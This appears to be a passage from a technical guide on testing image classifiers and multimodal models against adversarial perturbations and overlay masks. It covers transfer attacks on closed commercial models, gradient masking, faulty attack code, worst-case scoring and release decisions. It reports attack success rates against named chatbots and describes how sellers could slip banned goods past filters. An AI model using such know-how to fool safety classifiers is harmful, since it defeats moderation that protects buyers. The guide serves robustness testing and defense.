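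The human check should include answers that the judge passed as well as those it failed. In an invented example, a judge marks 200 of 1,000 answers as failures. People check 100 of these and find 10 acceptable. They also check 100 of the 800 passes and find 5 that should have failed. The corrected number of failures is 200 × 0.90 + 800 × 0.05 = 220, so the failure rate is 22% instead of 20%.

That correction is rough, because 5 errors in 100 passes is consistent with a true error rate of about 2% to 11%, or about 13 to 90 missed failures among the 800. When most answers pass, the checkers should spend most of their time on the passes. If two people often disagree about the same answer, the failure rule needs rewriting before anyone relies on the judge.

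Developers often publish a document called a system card when they release a model. If the card reports a test result for altered images, then to interpret it readers need to know the prompts, the number of runs, what counted as a failure, who or what judged the answers, and how much the images could be changed. Without these details, a statement that the model resists adversarial images could describe almost any result.

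### Attacks on closed commercial models

The developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini don't release the weights, so outside researchers must rely on transfer. Jia and colleagues computed perturbations on five open surrogate models and tested them on closed ones, with 1,000 pairs of pictures for each. They changed no colour value by more than 16, twice the common setting of 8. The table includes three of the newer models they tested in August 2026, each next to an earlier model from the same company. An attack counted as successful if the judge found the model's description close enough to the target.

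| Model | Earlier attack (MPCAttack) | Attack by Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The newer GPT and Claude models were somewhat harder to fool and the newer Gemini was slightly easier, but the attack still worked more than half the time on all of them. The choice of attack affects how much progress a developer seems to have made. From the older GPT model to the newer one, the success rate fell by 13.8 points with the earlier attack but only 8.2 points with the newer attack.

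Another attack, in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. A developer can't assume that a new version is safer just because it is better at other tasks.

An attacker may not need to compute a new perturbation for each picture. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) reports on perturbations reused across pictures. On pictures not used in the optimisation, its method beat the best previous one by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0, both of which are now old models.

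Results from different teams aren't directly comparable, even when the attack and model have the same names. Jia's team measured a 62.1% success rate for MPCAttack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Nie's team measured 76.7%. With 1,000 pairs in each test, chance can't plausibly explain a gap of almost 15 points. The teams used different target pictures, and their model settings or judging may also have differed.

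The success rate depends heavily on how much the attacker may change the image. The attack by Nie's team succeeded an average of 81.4% of the time across six commercial models when it could change each colour value by up to 16, 67.3% when the limit was 12 and 47.7% when it was 8.

Ordinary image processing helps, but not enough. Jia's team tested six defences on 100 pairs per model and averaged the results over six commercial models. JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a median filter cut it to 60.5%. The best defence, a neural network that tries to remove perturbations, still left it at 58.7%. The developer would also have to measure how much each filter reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

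The starting figure of 85.5% looks too high. The same attack averaged 75.0% against the same six models on the full 1,000 pairs. Jia's team had chosen the attack's settings by testing them on 100 pairs per model, apparently the same pairs that produced the 85.5% figure, which would raise the rate on those pairs. The smaller set may also have been easier by chance. The falls after filtering are more reliable than the absolute rates.

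In these tests, the perturbations covered the whole picture, as they could when a user uploads an edited file to a chatbot. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, including a picture of a panda that all three described as a dog. Whole-picture perturbations don't represent stickers or a seller's overlays.

The earlier overlay results for PaliGemma came from a classification layer that the researchers had added, not from the model's written answers, so they don't settle the seller's case either. A developer who expects overlays has to test the complete model on them and grade its written answers.

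## Checking that the test itself is sound

A tester can grade every answer correctly and still get a misleading failure rate. If the attack was too weak, the rate is too low and the model looks more robust than it is. The rate is too high if the masks damaged the images so much that people would have failed on them too.

### Attacks that are too weak

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020), Dong, Fu and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 models. Eight of the models classify pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The table shows the accuracy of two of these eight, PGD-AT and ADP. PGD-AT is a network trained on adversarial images. ADP combines several networks that were encouraged during training to make different predictions. Each attack could change every colour value by up to 8.

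| Attack | Access | PGD-AT | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% | 94.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method | White-box | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| Iterative version of the same method | White-box | 48.3% | 12.2% |
| NATTACK, a search by random sampling | Black-box | 48.6% | 2.4% |

ADP got almost everything wrong under NATTACK, which uses no gradients from the model. But a developer who stopped testing after the fast gradient sign method would have concluded that the two models were equally robust.

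This pattern suggests gradient masking, in which the model's gradients no longer point the attacker towards errors that still exist. Developers can easily cause it by accident. Suppose a classifier scores two labels and the correct one leads by 4. The wrong label then has a probability of about e⁻⁴, or 2%, and the gradient of the loss is proportional to that probability. If the developer multiplies all the scores by 100, the lead becomes 400 and the probability falls to about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the program stores zero. This makes the gradient zero everywhere, and the fast gradient sign method returns the picture unchanged. The model still gives every picture the same label as before, so it is no more robust.

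Three results should make a tester suspicious:

- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack under the same limit. An attacker with the weights can also run any black-box attack, so the extra access can't be a disadvantage.
- Extra steps don't raise the success rate, although many pictures still survive. The gradients may be leading nowhere.
- The attack fails on some pictures even with no limit on the change. An attacker who can set every pixel could swap in a picture of something else, so the success rate should be close to 100%.

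None of these proves gradient masking. NATTACK could make up to 20,000 queries per picture, so its larger budget may explain part of ADP's collapse. A success rate may also stop rising because the attack has found nearly every failure. This is the more likely explanation for PGD-AT, which kept almost the same accuracy under two very different attack methods.

A bug in the attack can produce the same results, so the tester should also run the same code on a model with no defence. In Dong's experiments, the iterative attack reduced such a model's accuracy from 92.6% to 0.0%. If an attack fails even on an undefended model, there is a problem with the code or its settings.

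Gradient masking can weaken region optimisers and trained generators, but not overlay masks, because drawing them doesn't use gradients. If an optimiser can set the same pixels as a fixed pattern but fools the model less often, the optimisation has failed, because copying the pattern would have fooled the model just as often.

### AutoAttack and attacks adapted to the defence

AutoAttack is a standard package that runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of APGD, an iterative gradient attack that shortens its steps when progress stalls. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify the image. The fourth, Square Attack, changes randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradients.

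One of the APGD attacks uses a loss designed to withstand the scaling problem described above. In its basic form, it is:

loss = −(z_y − z_o) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, z_o is the highest score among the other labels, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the scores are 12, 8 and 2 and the first label is correct, the loss is −4/10, or −0.4. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −400/1,000, which is also −0.4, so the gradient doesn't vanish.

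RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranks published models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. On its late-2020 leaderboard, one defence's accuracy fell from 93.79% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures to 0.26% under attack, and another's fell from 91.03% to zero.

A fixed package can't account for every defence, so RobustBench restricts the models it accepts. They must have usable gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation before producing an output. According to RobustBench, defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

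The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs for the particular defence. Suppose a marketplace rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the picture to its model. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient through the filter is zero. The tester therefore computes the loss with the real filter in place, but computes the gradient as if the filter left every value unchanged. This gradient is approximate, but it usually points in a useful direction.

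When a defence adds random noise, the tester averages the gradient over many draws of the noise, as a patch optimiser averages over views. Dong and colleagues did this for a model called RSE, which has 86.1% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Accuracy fell to 23.5% under an iterative attack that used the averaged gradient, but only to 79.7% under a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries, because the noise made those estimates inaccurate.

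A model that does well under AutoAttack can still do worse under an attack adapted to its defence. MeanSparse, an addition to hardened networks, suppresses small variations in their internal features. With it, the strongest network scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced this to 73.10%, which moved the model from first to second place on RobustBench. Developers should therefore test a defence with an attack adapted to it before they count a pass under AutoAttack.

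RobustBench objects that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and that nobody can standardise them. That is a good reason to leave them out of a leaderboard's routine tests, but a developer has only one system to test before release and can usually make time for the work.

### Faults in the attack code

A good attack can perform badly because of how it is coded. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine models. The code came from six public libraries and the attacks' inventors. Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, including those that compute gradients. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, but its breakdown of 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet adds up to 650.

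To score the attacks, the team first combined them all, taking for each picture the smallest perturbation that any attack had found. They then plotted the share of pictures still classified correctly against the size of the perturbation, once for the combined attack and once for each attack alone:

optimality = (B − A) / (B − A*)

A is the area under the single attack's curve, and A* is the area under the combined attack's curve. B is the area if no picture failed. For example, if B = 9, A* = 3 and A = 4.5, the optimality is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 75%. A single attack that always matched the combined one would score 100%. None did, so running several good attacks finds more failures than running the best one alone.

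Only a few implementations came close. APGD's scores depended heavily on which code was used. With a limit on the sum of all the changes to a CIFAR-10 picture, the original code scored 90.9% and the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored 26%. By default, the Toolbox starts the attack from five random points instead of one, so it used up its budget before trying smaller perturbations. The difference was smaller under the pixel bound, at 97.5% against 77.5%. A tester can change the number of starts, so these scores reflect the Toolbox's default settings more than its method.

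Using the inventors' own code doesn't reliably solve the problem either. On ImageNet, under the pixel bound, the original APGD scored 39.1%, while the AdvLib library's version scored 97%. AdvLib uses the ratio loss by default, and the original used the ordinary loss.

Some programs crashed. For instance, the DeepFool attack in the TorchAttacks library stopped with an error if a label in the batch equalled the number of classes. Low success rates are easier to miss than crashes. One attack in the Foolbox library fooled the CIFAR-10 models on only 38% to 43% of pictures, even with no limit on the perturbation, and a tester could easily mistake its failures for robustness in the models. Many programs also return the last picture they tried instead of the best one they found. Cinà and his colleagues corrected for this by keeping the best picture, which is also good practice for anyone writing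 a patch optimiser.

AttackBench doesn't cover patches or overlays, so it can't show whether the Toolbox's patch attack works well. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises practitioners to audit attack code before relying on it. For a patch, a tester could let the mask cover the whole picture and attack an undefended model. The model should fail almost every time. It also helps to compare results from two libraries, using the same number of steps and starts.

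### Why RobustBench scores don't predict resistance to masks

In June 2024, MeanSparse raised the highest score on ImageNet under AutoAttack from 59.56% to 59.64%, though later entries may have scored higher. The score is robust accuracy, the share of all test pictures that the model classified correctly both unaltered and under every attack. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

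We can infer little from that figure about a grid of circles. A black overlay at opacity 128 can easily change a colour value by 100, which is 25 times the limit. A network can also learn to ignore faint noise without learning to recognise a knife behind a row of hexagons.

Hardening against small perturbations may still help a little. Dong and colleagues found that models trained against pixel-bounded attacks also resisted attacks with a limit on overall squared change, and in the ready-made patch tests described earlier, similarly hardened models lost less accuracy than expected. Neither result involved overlays, and the comparison of 36 models can't show whether the benefit extends to them, because it didn't include models hardened against pixel-bounded attacks. RobustBench began with small perturbations because researchers had studied them most, with other kinds planned for later. Until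 a developer has tested a model with the masks, a high position on the RobustBench leaderboard isn't evidence that the model will withstand them.

### Pictures that people can't read

The opposite error is to count it as a failure when the model misclassifies a picture that no longer shows anything recognisable. Every classifier fails on a black rectangle, but a seller gains nothing by uploading one.

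Zimmerli and colleagues tested one of their masks on people. Six participants looked at ImageNette pictures under nested hexagons and chose among ten classes, with no time limit. Each person saw 25 pictures at each of four opacities. The team also gave all the ImageNette pictures to five models and restricted their answers to the same ten classes. One of the models was a ResNet50 that the team had trained further on pictures with triangular masks.

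| Opacity | People | ResNet50 | ResNet50 trained on masks | ViT-B-16 | CLIP ViT-B-16 | DINOv2-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 97.3% | 89.3% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 96.3% | 99.3% |
| 96 | 96.0% | 52.1% | 97.4% | 90.0% | 87.4% | 95.8% |
| 128 | 93.3% | 26.2% | 87.2% | 59.5% | 69.1% | 86.5% |

At opacity 128, people gave 140 correct answers out of 150. If the answers were independent, that is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 88% to 96%. Most of the pictures were still readable, but as many as one in eight may not have been. This uncertainty hardly affects the result for the ordinary ResNet50, which got almost three quarters of the pictures wrong, but it matters a great deal for DINOv2-B, whose error rate of 13.5% is only slightly above the roughly 12% that people's might be.

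The answers probably weren't fully independent. The team doesn't say whether the participants saw the same 25 pictures. If they did, and mostly struggled with the same ones, the 150 answers would carry little more information than 25, and the range would widen towards 77% to 98%.

Zimmerli and colleagues claim that people were more robust than the models at every opacity. Their figures don't support this, since three models scored higher than people at opacity 64 and one did at 96, though these differences are small enough to be chance. They also state that the best models got about 13% of the pictures wrong at opacity 128 and that people identified those pictures correctly. But people saw only a small sample and made mistakes too, so the study can't show that people would have correctly identified the pictures the models missed.

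The larger problem is that results on ten easily distinguished classes can't validate a test with a thousand. ImageNette contains one breed of dog, the English springer, so someone who can barely make out a dog behind the hexagons will choose the right answer. ImageNet has more than 100 breeds, including the similar Welsh springer spaniel, so the same person might well choose the wrong breed.

The choice of classes greatly affects the models' results. Under the same mask at opacity 128, DINOv2-B lost about 13% of its accuracy when it chose among ten classes, but the attack success rate was 60.2% when it chose among all 1,000. People's accuracy on the 1,000-class task is unknown, so some of that 60.2% may come from pictures that nobody could label precisely. The study also didn't include the circle mask, which at opacity 140 was the most damaging attack on many of the 36 models.

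For a release test, people should be given the same task as the product. A marketplace should ask them whether a listing shows a banned knife, since a buyer doesn't need to name the model. The tester should show them pictures at every opacity in the test, mixed with unaltered ones to check that they are paying attention. It is best to use many different pictures and have three people judge each, so that one careless answer doesn't decide the result. If at least two of the three can't recognise the object, the tester should exclude that picture from the attack success rate and report the number of exclusions.

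### Control conditions

A control is a version of the test without the feature that is supposed to cause the failures. The simplest control for an overlay is to run the generator with the opacity set to 0. The program still opens, resizes, compresses and saves each picture, so any loss of accuracy at this setting comes from the processing. Suppose a model gets 80% of the original files right, 77% after processing at opacity 0 and 60% with the mask. The mask then accounts for 17 of the 20 points lost, whereas a tester who compared masked pictures only with the original files would attribute all 20 to it.

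Small image-processing steps can change how models rank. In May 2022, RobustBench removed an unnecessary resize and crop from its ImageNet test of robustness to blur, noise and similar corruptions, and the top two models swapped places.

Another control replaces the pattern with random blotches of the same colour and opacity, covering the same area. If circles fool a model on 60% of pictures and blotches on 20%, the arrangement of the circles causes many of the errors. If blotches reach 55%, most of the errors come from obscuring part of the picture. The failure still matters in that case, because a seller can add blotches as easily as circles, but engineers can use the comparison to decide what to repair.

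Differences in covered area can also distort a comparison between masks. Zimmerli and colleagues rotated a triangular mask by 45 degrees to see whether rotation mattered. The rotated mask fooled an ordinary ResNet50 only 25.8% of the time, the lowest rate of any mask in that experiment. The team suspects that it left part of the picture uncovered, in which case the low rate is not evidence about the effect of rotation. A tester should calculate the covered area for every mask and adjust the patterns until the areas match.

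The last control is a held-out mask, which the developer must not use for training or tuning. The same experiment shows that this mask has to differ from the training masks in more than shape. The team further trained three ResNet50 models on ImageNet pictures, adding masks at opacity 64 to half of the pictures. Masks made of five-sided and 20-sided polygons, which were not used in this training, fooled each model less than 16% of the time, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for the ordinary model.

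All three models, however, did worse on a colour scheme missing from their training. The one trained on randomly chosen masks in two colour schemes held up best. A developer who trained on triangles and held out only hexagons of the same colours would therefore have passed a model that sellers could fool by changing the colour. The held-out masks should differ from the training masks in colour as well as shape, and ideally in how the generator draws them.

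### Testing at several strengths

A robustness curve plots accuracy or attack success rate against the strength of the attack. Dong and colleagues recommend curves because the ranking of models can change as the attack gets stronger. In their tests, TRADES, another model trained on adversarial images, was more accurate than PGD-AT when white-box attacks could change each colour value by about 13, but less accurate when they could change it by about 38. Dong and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of steps or queries, which shows how much work an attack takes.

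Opacity is the natural measure of an overlay's strength. In the hexagon test, ViT-B-16 was about 3 points more accurate than CLIP ViT-B-16 at opacity 96, but almost 10 points less accurate at 128. Two CLIP models also swapped ranks in the circle test. Measuring accuracy at four or five opacities would show such changes in ranking.

The curve should include people's accuracy on the same pictures, to show where to stop raising the opacity. A seller can use any opacity at which buyers still recognise the knife, and will prefer the one that gets past the filter most often. That is usually just below the point where people begin to miss the knife, so the tester should examine opacities in that range most closely.

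A curve can also expose a faulty attack. When a tester raises the pixel bound for an optimised perturbation, every change allowed before is still allowed, so the best possible success rate can't fall. A clear drop means the optimiser missed failures it could have found. Overlays don't follow this rule strictly, because a darker circle replaces the lighter one, and the model may perform better with the darker one on some pictures.

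### A checklist of symptoms

| Symptom | Likely fault | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | Gradient masking, or too few white-box steps | Add steps, change the loss and adapt the attack to the defence |
| More steps don't help, and other attacks find more failures | Gradient masking or a bad step size | Shorten the steps and start from several random points |
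| The attack fails with no limit on the change | A bug in the attack, or gradient masking | Run the same code on an undefended model |
| Two libraries give different rates for the same attack | Different default settings | Match the loss, steps and starts |
| An optimised pattern does worse than a fixed one on the same pixels | Failed optimisation | Start from the fixed pattern and keep the best result |
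| Accuracy drops at opacity 0 | Damage from resizing or compression | Put the originals through the same processing |
| Random blotches do as much damage as the mask | The model depends on the hidden area, whatever the pattern | Compare masks of equal area |
| People fail on the same pictures | The mask is too heavy | Lower the opacity or leave those pictures out |
| The model resists familiar masks but fails on held-out ones | Training or tuning that fits only the known masks | Train on more colours and shapes, then test with new held-out masks |
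| Two models swap places as opacity rises | A ranking based on one strength | Report the whole curve |

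## Computing the score and deciding on release

A test produces a table with one row per image and one column per mask, and the people who decide on release need a few summary numbers from it. In the invented example used throughout this section, a marketplace is testing a classifier that flags prohibited goods in listing photographs. The tester collects 1,000 photographs of prohibited goods, and the classifier flags 900 of them unaltered. The tester then applies three overlay masks, A, B and C, separately to each photograph. A mask breaks an image if the classifier flagged the original but misses the masked copy. Mask A breaks 90 of the 900 flagged images, mask B breaks 117 and mask C breaks 135, so their attack success rates are 10%, 13% and 15%, with a mean of 12.7%.

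### The worst-case attack success rate

That mean is the success rate of a seller who picks one of the three masks at random, and few sellers would do that. A seller who has heard which mask works best will use C and succeed 15% of the time. A seller who can re-upload a rejected photograph can try all three masks and needs only one to work. To measure the risk from that seller, the tester counts the images on which at least one mask succeeds.

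| Masks that break the image | Images |
|---|---|
| None | 675 |
| One | 135 |
| Two | 63 |
| All three | 27 |

The last three rows add up to 225 images. The worst-case attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that at least one attack in the test set breaks, is therefore 225/900, or 25%, which is about twice the mean.

The worst-case rate can't be calculated from the three separate rates, because it depends on how many images failed under more than one mask. It would be 15% if mask C had broken every image that A or B broke, and 38% (342/900) if no image had failed under more than one mask. So the tester has to keep the result for each image.

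Goodfellow (2018) called this way of counting "attack bundling" in *New CleverHans Feature* and criticised the common practice of reporting only the most successful attack. If each of 100 attacks fools the model on a different one of 100 images, every attack has a success rate of 1%, but an attacker who can choose a different attack for each image always succeeds.

Real results fall between these extremes. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), three attacks under the same limit cut an ordinary digit classifier's accuracy to 11.0%, 10.4% and 31.0%, and choosing the worst attack for each image cut it to 8.5%. The gap between the strongest single attack and the combined result was smaller for a network trained against three kinds of perturbation in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019). It kept 48.0%, 64.3% and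 53.0% accuracy against each kind separately, and 47.0% against all of them together.

Models with similar mean attack success rates can also differ widely under the most damaging mask. Across seven of the newer polygon masks that Zimmerli and colleagues tested, the mean rate was 38.9% for a CLIP ViT-L-14 trained on OpenAI's dataset, 39.6% for CLIP ViT-H-14 and 39.7% for DINOv2-S. Under the single most damaging mask, the rates were 68.9%, 87.4% and 90.1%. For each model, the share of images on which at least one of the seven masks succeeded must be at least that high.

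The worst case assumes that the attacker can try every attack. Goodfellow notes that some services ban accounts that seem to be experimenting. Suppose the marketplace closes an account after two rejected uploads. Masks B and C, the best pair, together break 195 images, so a seller with two attempts succeeds 21.7% of the time instead of 25%. A ban helps less if sellers can easily open new accounts, and hardly at all if they have their own copy of the model, because they can test every mask in private and upload only one that works.

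*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) raises a different objection, that worst-case scores don't show how many of the permitted changes break an image. A defence that leaves every image breakable by a few of those changes gets the same score as no defence. The number matters most when attackers have few attempts. In the example, 135 of the 225 broken images fail under only one mask, so a seller who guesses the mask will often be wrong. Publishing the table above alongside the 25% score gives readers both measures.

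The worst-case rate also depends on which attacks the tester ran, since adding an attack can raise the rate but never lower it. So two models' rates are comparable only if the same attacks were run on both, with the same number of steps or queries.

The strength of the attacks has to match too. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the permitted perturbation size in *Adversarial Frontiers*, all ten of their ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ranking. For overlays, the tester should calculate a worst-case rate at each opacity as well as one for the whole set.

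To save computation, Scionis's team built smaller sets of attacks by repeatedly adding whichever attack improved the result most per extra query. A tester could do the same with masks. Mask C finds 135 broken images, B adds another 60 and A another 30. Using only B and C would find 87% of the failures with two thirds of the queries, which is good enough for engineers' daily checks. The final test should still include every mask, because retraining can change which ones do the most damage.

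### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy, the score that RobustBench uses, is based on all the test images. In the example, the classifier flags 675 of the 1,000 photographs both unaltered and under every mask, so it is 67.5%. The same figure follows from the other two:

robust accuracy = accuracy × (1 − worst-case attack success rate) = 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675

The two scores don't always improve together. Suppose engineers adjust the classifier and it then misclassifies 20 more unaltered photographs, all of them among the 225 that a mask could break. The worst-case attack success rate falls from 25% to 205/880, or 23.3%, because those 20 images no longer count. The classifier resists masks no better than before, and its robust accuracy is still 67.5%. But the tester can't tell from robust accuracy alone whether errors come from masks or ordinary mistakes, so the tester should report both scores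 and the accuracy on unaltered images.

Both scores are also likely to make the model look more robust than it is, because sellers may find masks that the tester didn't try. *Stop Walking in Circles!* (2025) explains that checking every permitted change to an image is generally impossible in practice.

All the photographs in the example show banned goods, so every error lets a banned item through. On a mixed test set, overall accuracy can hide how often the model makes the error an attacker wants. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026), an attack confined to a band along the bottom of the image reduced the accuracy of a detector of AI-generated pictures from 99.2% to 82.0%. The share of fake pictures that the detector accepted as real rose from 1.0% to 35.6%.

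### How precise is 25%?

Another sample of 900 flagged photographs would have given a slightly different rate. The Wilson interval estimates the range of true rates that are compatible with the result:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of images it is based on, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.25 and n = 900, the centre is 0.2511 and the half-width is 0.0283, so the interval runs from about 22.3% to 27.9%.

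The textbook interval, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same answer here but is unreliable when failures are rare. If a mask caused a failure on 1 image out of 40, the textbook interval would run from −2.3% to 7.3%, which includes impossible negative rates. Wilson's formula gives 0.4% to 12.9%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends against the textbook method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The subgroups that matter most in a release test, such as photographs of guns, are often that small.

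The formula also assumes the images are independent. Photographs from one seller often share a background, a camera and an object, so if a mask breaks one, it will probably break the others. Suppose the 900 images came from 300 sellers with three photographs each, and results for photographs from the same seller had a correlation of 0.5. The sample would carry about as much information as 900/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 450 independent images, and the interval would widen to between 21.2% and 29.2%.

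A tester who doesn't know the correlation can use a bootstrap instead. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) describes a case with repeated measurements of the same people, in which a program resampled the people at random, with replacement, 10,000 times and recalculated the score each time. For the marketplace, the tester would resample sellers, keep each seller's photographs and their results under all three masks together, and take the middle 95% of the recalculated worst-case rates.

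None of these intervals accounts for the choice of masks. A fourth mask might raise the worst case to 33%, well above the range of 22.3% to 27.9%, even if the calculation is correct.

### Estimating the rate from accuracies alone

Testers who have only the accuracy before and after the change, perhaps because they lost the individual results, can use the shortcut that Zimmerli's team applied to ImageNet-R:

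estimated attack success rate = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The shortcut of dividing the drop in accuracy by the original accuracy is exact only if the mask never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Suppose mask C turns 135 of the 900 right answers wrong but also makes the classifier flag 30 of the 100 banned items it had missed. The classifier now gets 900 − 135 + 30 = 795 photographs right, an accuracy of 79.5%. The shortcut gives (90 − 79.5)/90, or 11.7%, although the true rate is 135/900, or 15%. The error of 3.3 points is the number of corrected answers divided by the number originally right, 30/900.

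This is close to the average underestimate of 3.09 points that Zimmerli's team found. The error had a standard deviation of 1.93 points. The team argues that the shortcut still ranks models consistently, which is reasonable when the differences between models are large. If the errors for two models varied independently, the error in the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so a gap of 2 or 3 points between estimated rates isn't enough to tell which model is better.

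The possible error is larger for less accurate models, because they have more wrong answers for a mask to correct. For a classifier that starts at 90% accuracy, the error can't exceed 100/900, or 11.1 points. For one that starts at 60%, the limit is 400/600, or 66.7 points. In practice the error should be far below these limits, but comparing a strong model with a weak one requires more caution.

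The shortcut also can't produce a worst-case rate, since two accuracies don't show which images failed under which mask. A tester who has the originals should always count the broken images directly.

### Hardening a model by training it on masks

A developer whose model fails the test can harden it by training it further on altered images with the correct labels. Zimmerli's team did this with the three ResNet50 models mentioned in the previous section. They started each model from weights already trained on ImageNet and adjusted all the weights for three epochs (passes through the training set), in batches of 64 pictures, with masks at opacity 64 on half of the pictures. The three models' training differed only in the shapes and colours of the masks.

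| Model | Shapes in the training masks | Colour schemes |
|---|---|---|
| One-colour model | Triangles, four per row and column, each with two nested outlines | One |
| Two-colour model | The same triangles | Two |
| Random-mask model | A random choice of 3, 4, 6 or 10 sides, 2, 4, 7 or 10 shapes per row and column, and 2, 5 or 10 nested outlines | The same two |

The models performed well on new structures in familiar colours, including the five-sided and 20-sided polygons described in the previous section. Changing the number of shapes per row made little difference. When the team added a third nested triangle, the ordinary model's attack success rate was 3.3 times that of the weakest hardened model.

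Training on masked images also helped at a higher opacity. On the triangular mask, the attack success rate against the ordinary model rose from 33.7% at opacity 64 to 92.2% at opacity 128. The one-colour model, trained only at opacity 64, did slightly worse at 128 than at 64.

The one-colour model failed more often on the two colour schemes missing from its training. The two-colour model did better on both, even though one was also new to it. On two masks whose colours, shapes, density and nesting were all new, the random-mask model beat the other two models by a margin the paper gives as 18%. Varied training therefore seems to help with masks outside the training range.

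The three hardened models classified 75% to 77% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 80.0% for the original. The team didn't include a model trained for three more epochs on unmasked pictures, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the masks and how much from the extra training.

Against the five-sided mask, the gain clearly exceeds the loss. That mask fooled the ordinary model 38.7% of the time, so the model would get about 80.0 × (1 − 0.387) = 49% of pictures right both before and after the mask is added. A hardened model would get at least 63%, since all three had at least 75% accuracy and the mask fooled them less than 16% of the time. The experiment also took fairly little computing, since the whole study, including the tests of 36 models, used 322.5 hours on graphics cards.

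All the test masks came from the same generator as the training masks, and none was optimised against the hardened models. The results show that training on a few overlays can protect a model against similar ones, but not how it would do against a patch or a pattern drawn by another program.

### Retesting the marketplace classifier

The marketplace's engineers harden their classifier on masks A, B and C. Before they began, the tester held out mask D, which has different colours and shapes. The tester then tests the original and hardened classifiers with all four masks, using the same 1,000 photographs, none of which the engineers used for training.

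| | Original | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered photographs | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| Worst case over A, B and C | 225 of 900 (25.0%) | 44 of 880 (5.0%) |
| Held-out mask D | 162 of 900 (18.0%) | 154 of 880 (17.5%) |
| Worst case over all four masks | 297 of 900 (33.0%) | 176 of 880 (20.0%) |
| Robust accuracy under all four masks | 60.3% | 70.4% |

After hardening, mask D breaks about as many images as before, and the half-point difference could easily be chance. A developer who retested with only the training masks would miss this, report a fall from 25% to 5%, and conclude that hardening had solved the problem. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn against testing with only the attacks used in training, because the model may have adapted specifically to them.

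Suppose the marketplace had set a pass mark of 5% before the test, as in the earlier example. The 44 failures out of 880 images give a rate of exactly 5%, but the Wilson interval runs from 3.7% to 6.6%, so the true rate could well be above the pass mark. For the whole interval to lie below 5%, there could be at most 31 failures. The plan should state whether the estimate or the upper end of the interval has to meet the pass mark. The upper end is the safer choice when an error could injure someone, but it requires more images.

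The two versions didn't correctly flag exactly the same photographs originally, so part of any difference in their scores may come from comparing different images. Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, in *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness*, dealt with a similar problem by storing the index of every image and scoring the original and altered sets on the same subset. Here the tester could repeat the calculation using only the photographs that both versions originally flagged.

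If the engineers now add mask D's colours to the training set, mask D is no longer held out and the tester needs a new mask. The engineers may also learn from the retest without seeing the mask, because being told that the classifier failed on "a mask with new colours" is enough to guide the next round of training. A tester who expects several rounds should prepare several held-out masks at the start and use each once.

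### Release, limit, review or delay

The hardened classifier fails the 5% pass mark when mask D is included. The marketplace has four options, and the choice depends on how much harm an error does and how hard attackers are likely to try.

| Decision | Harm of an error | Attacker's likely effort | A suitable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Small and easy to reverse | Little, because nobody gains much | A program that sorts a user's own holiday photographs |
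| Release with limits | Moderate, or serious only in some categories | Simple edits and a few retries | A filter for counterfeit handbags that doesn't yet cover weapons |
| Add human review | Serious, but a person can step in before the harm occurs | Repeated attempts by people who profit | A filter for knives and guns |
| Delay | Severe, with no time for a person to step in | Even a single attempt could be enough | A road-sign reader that controls braking |

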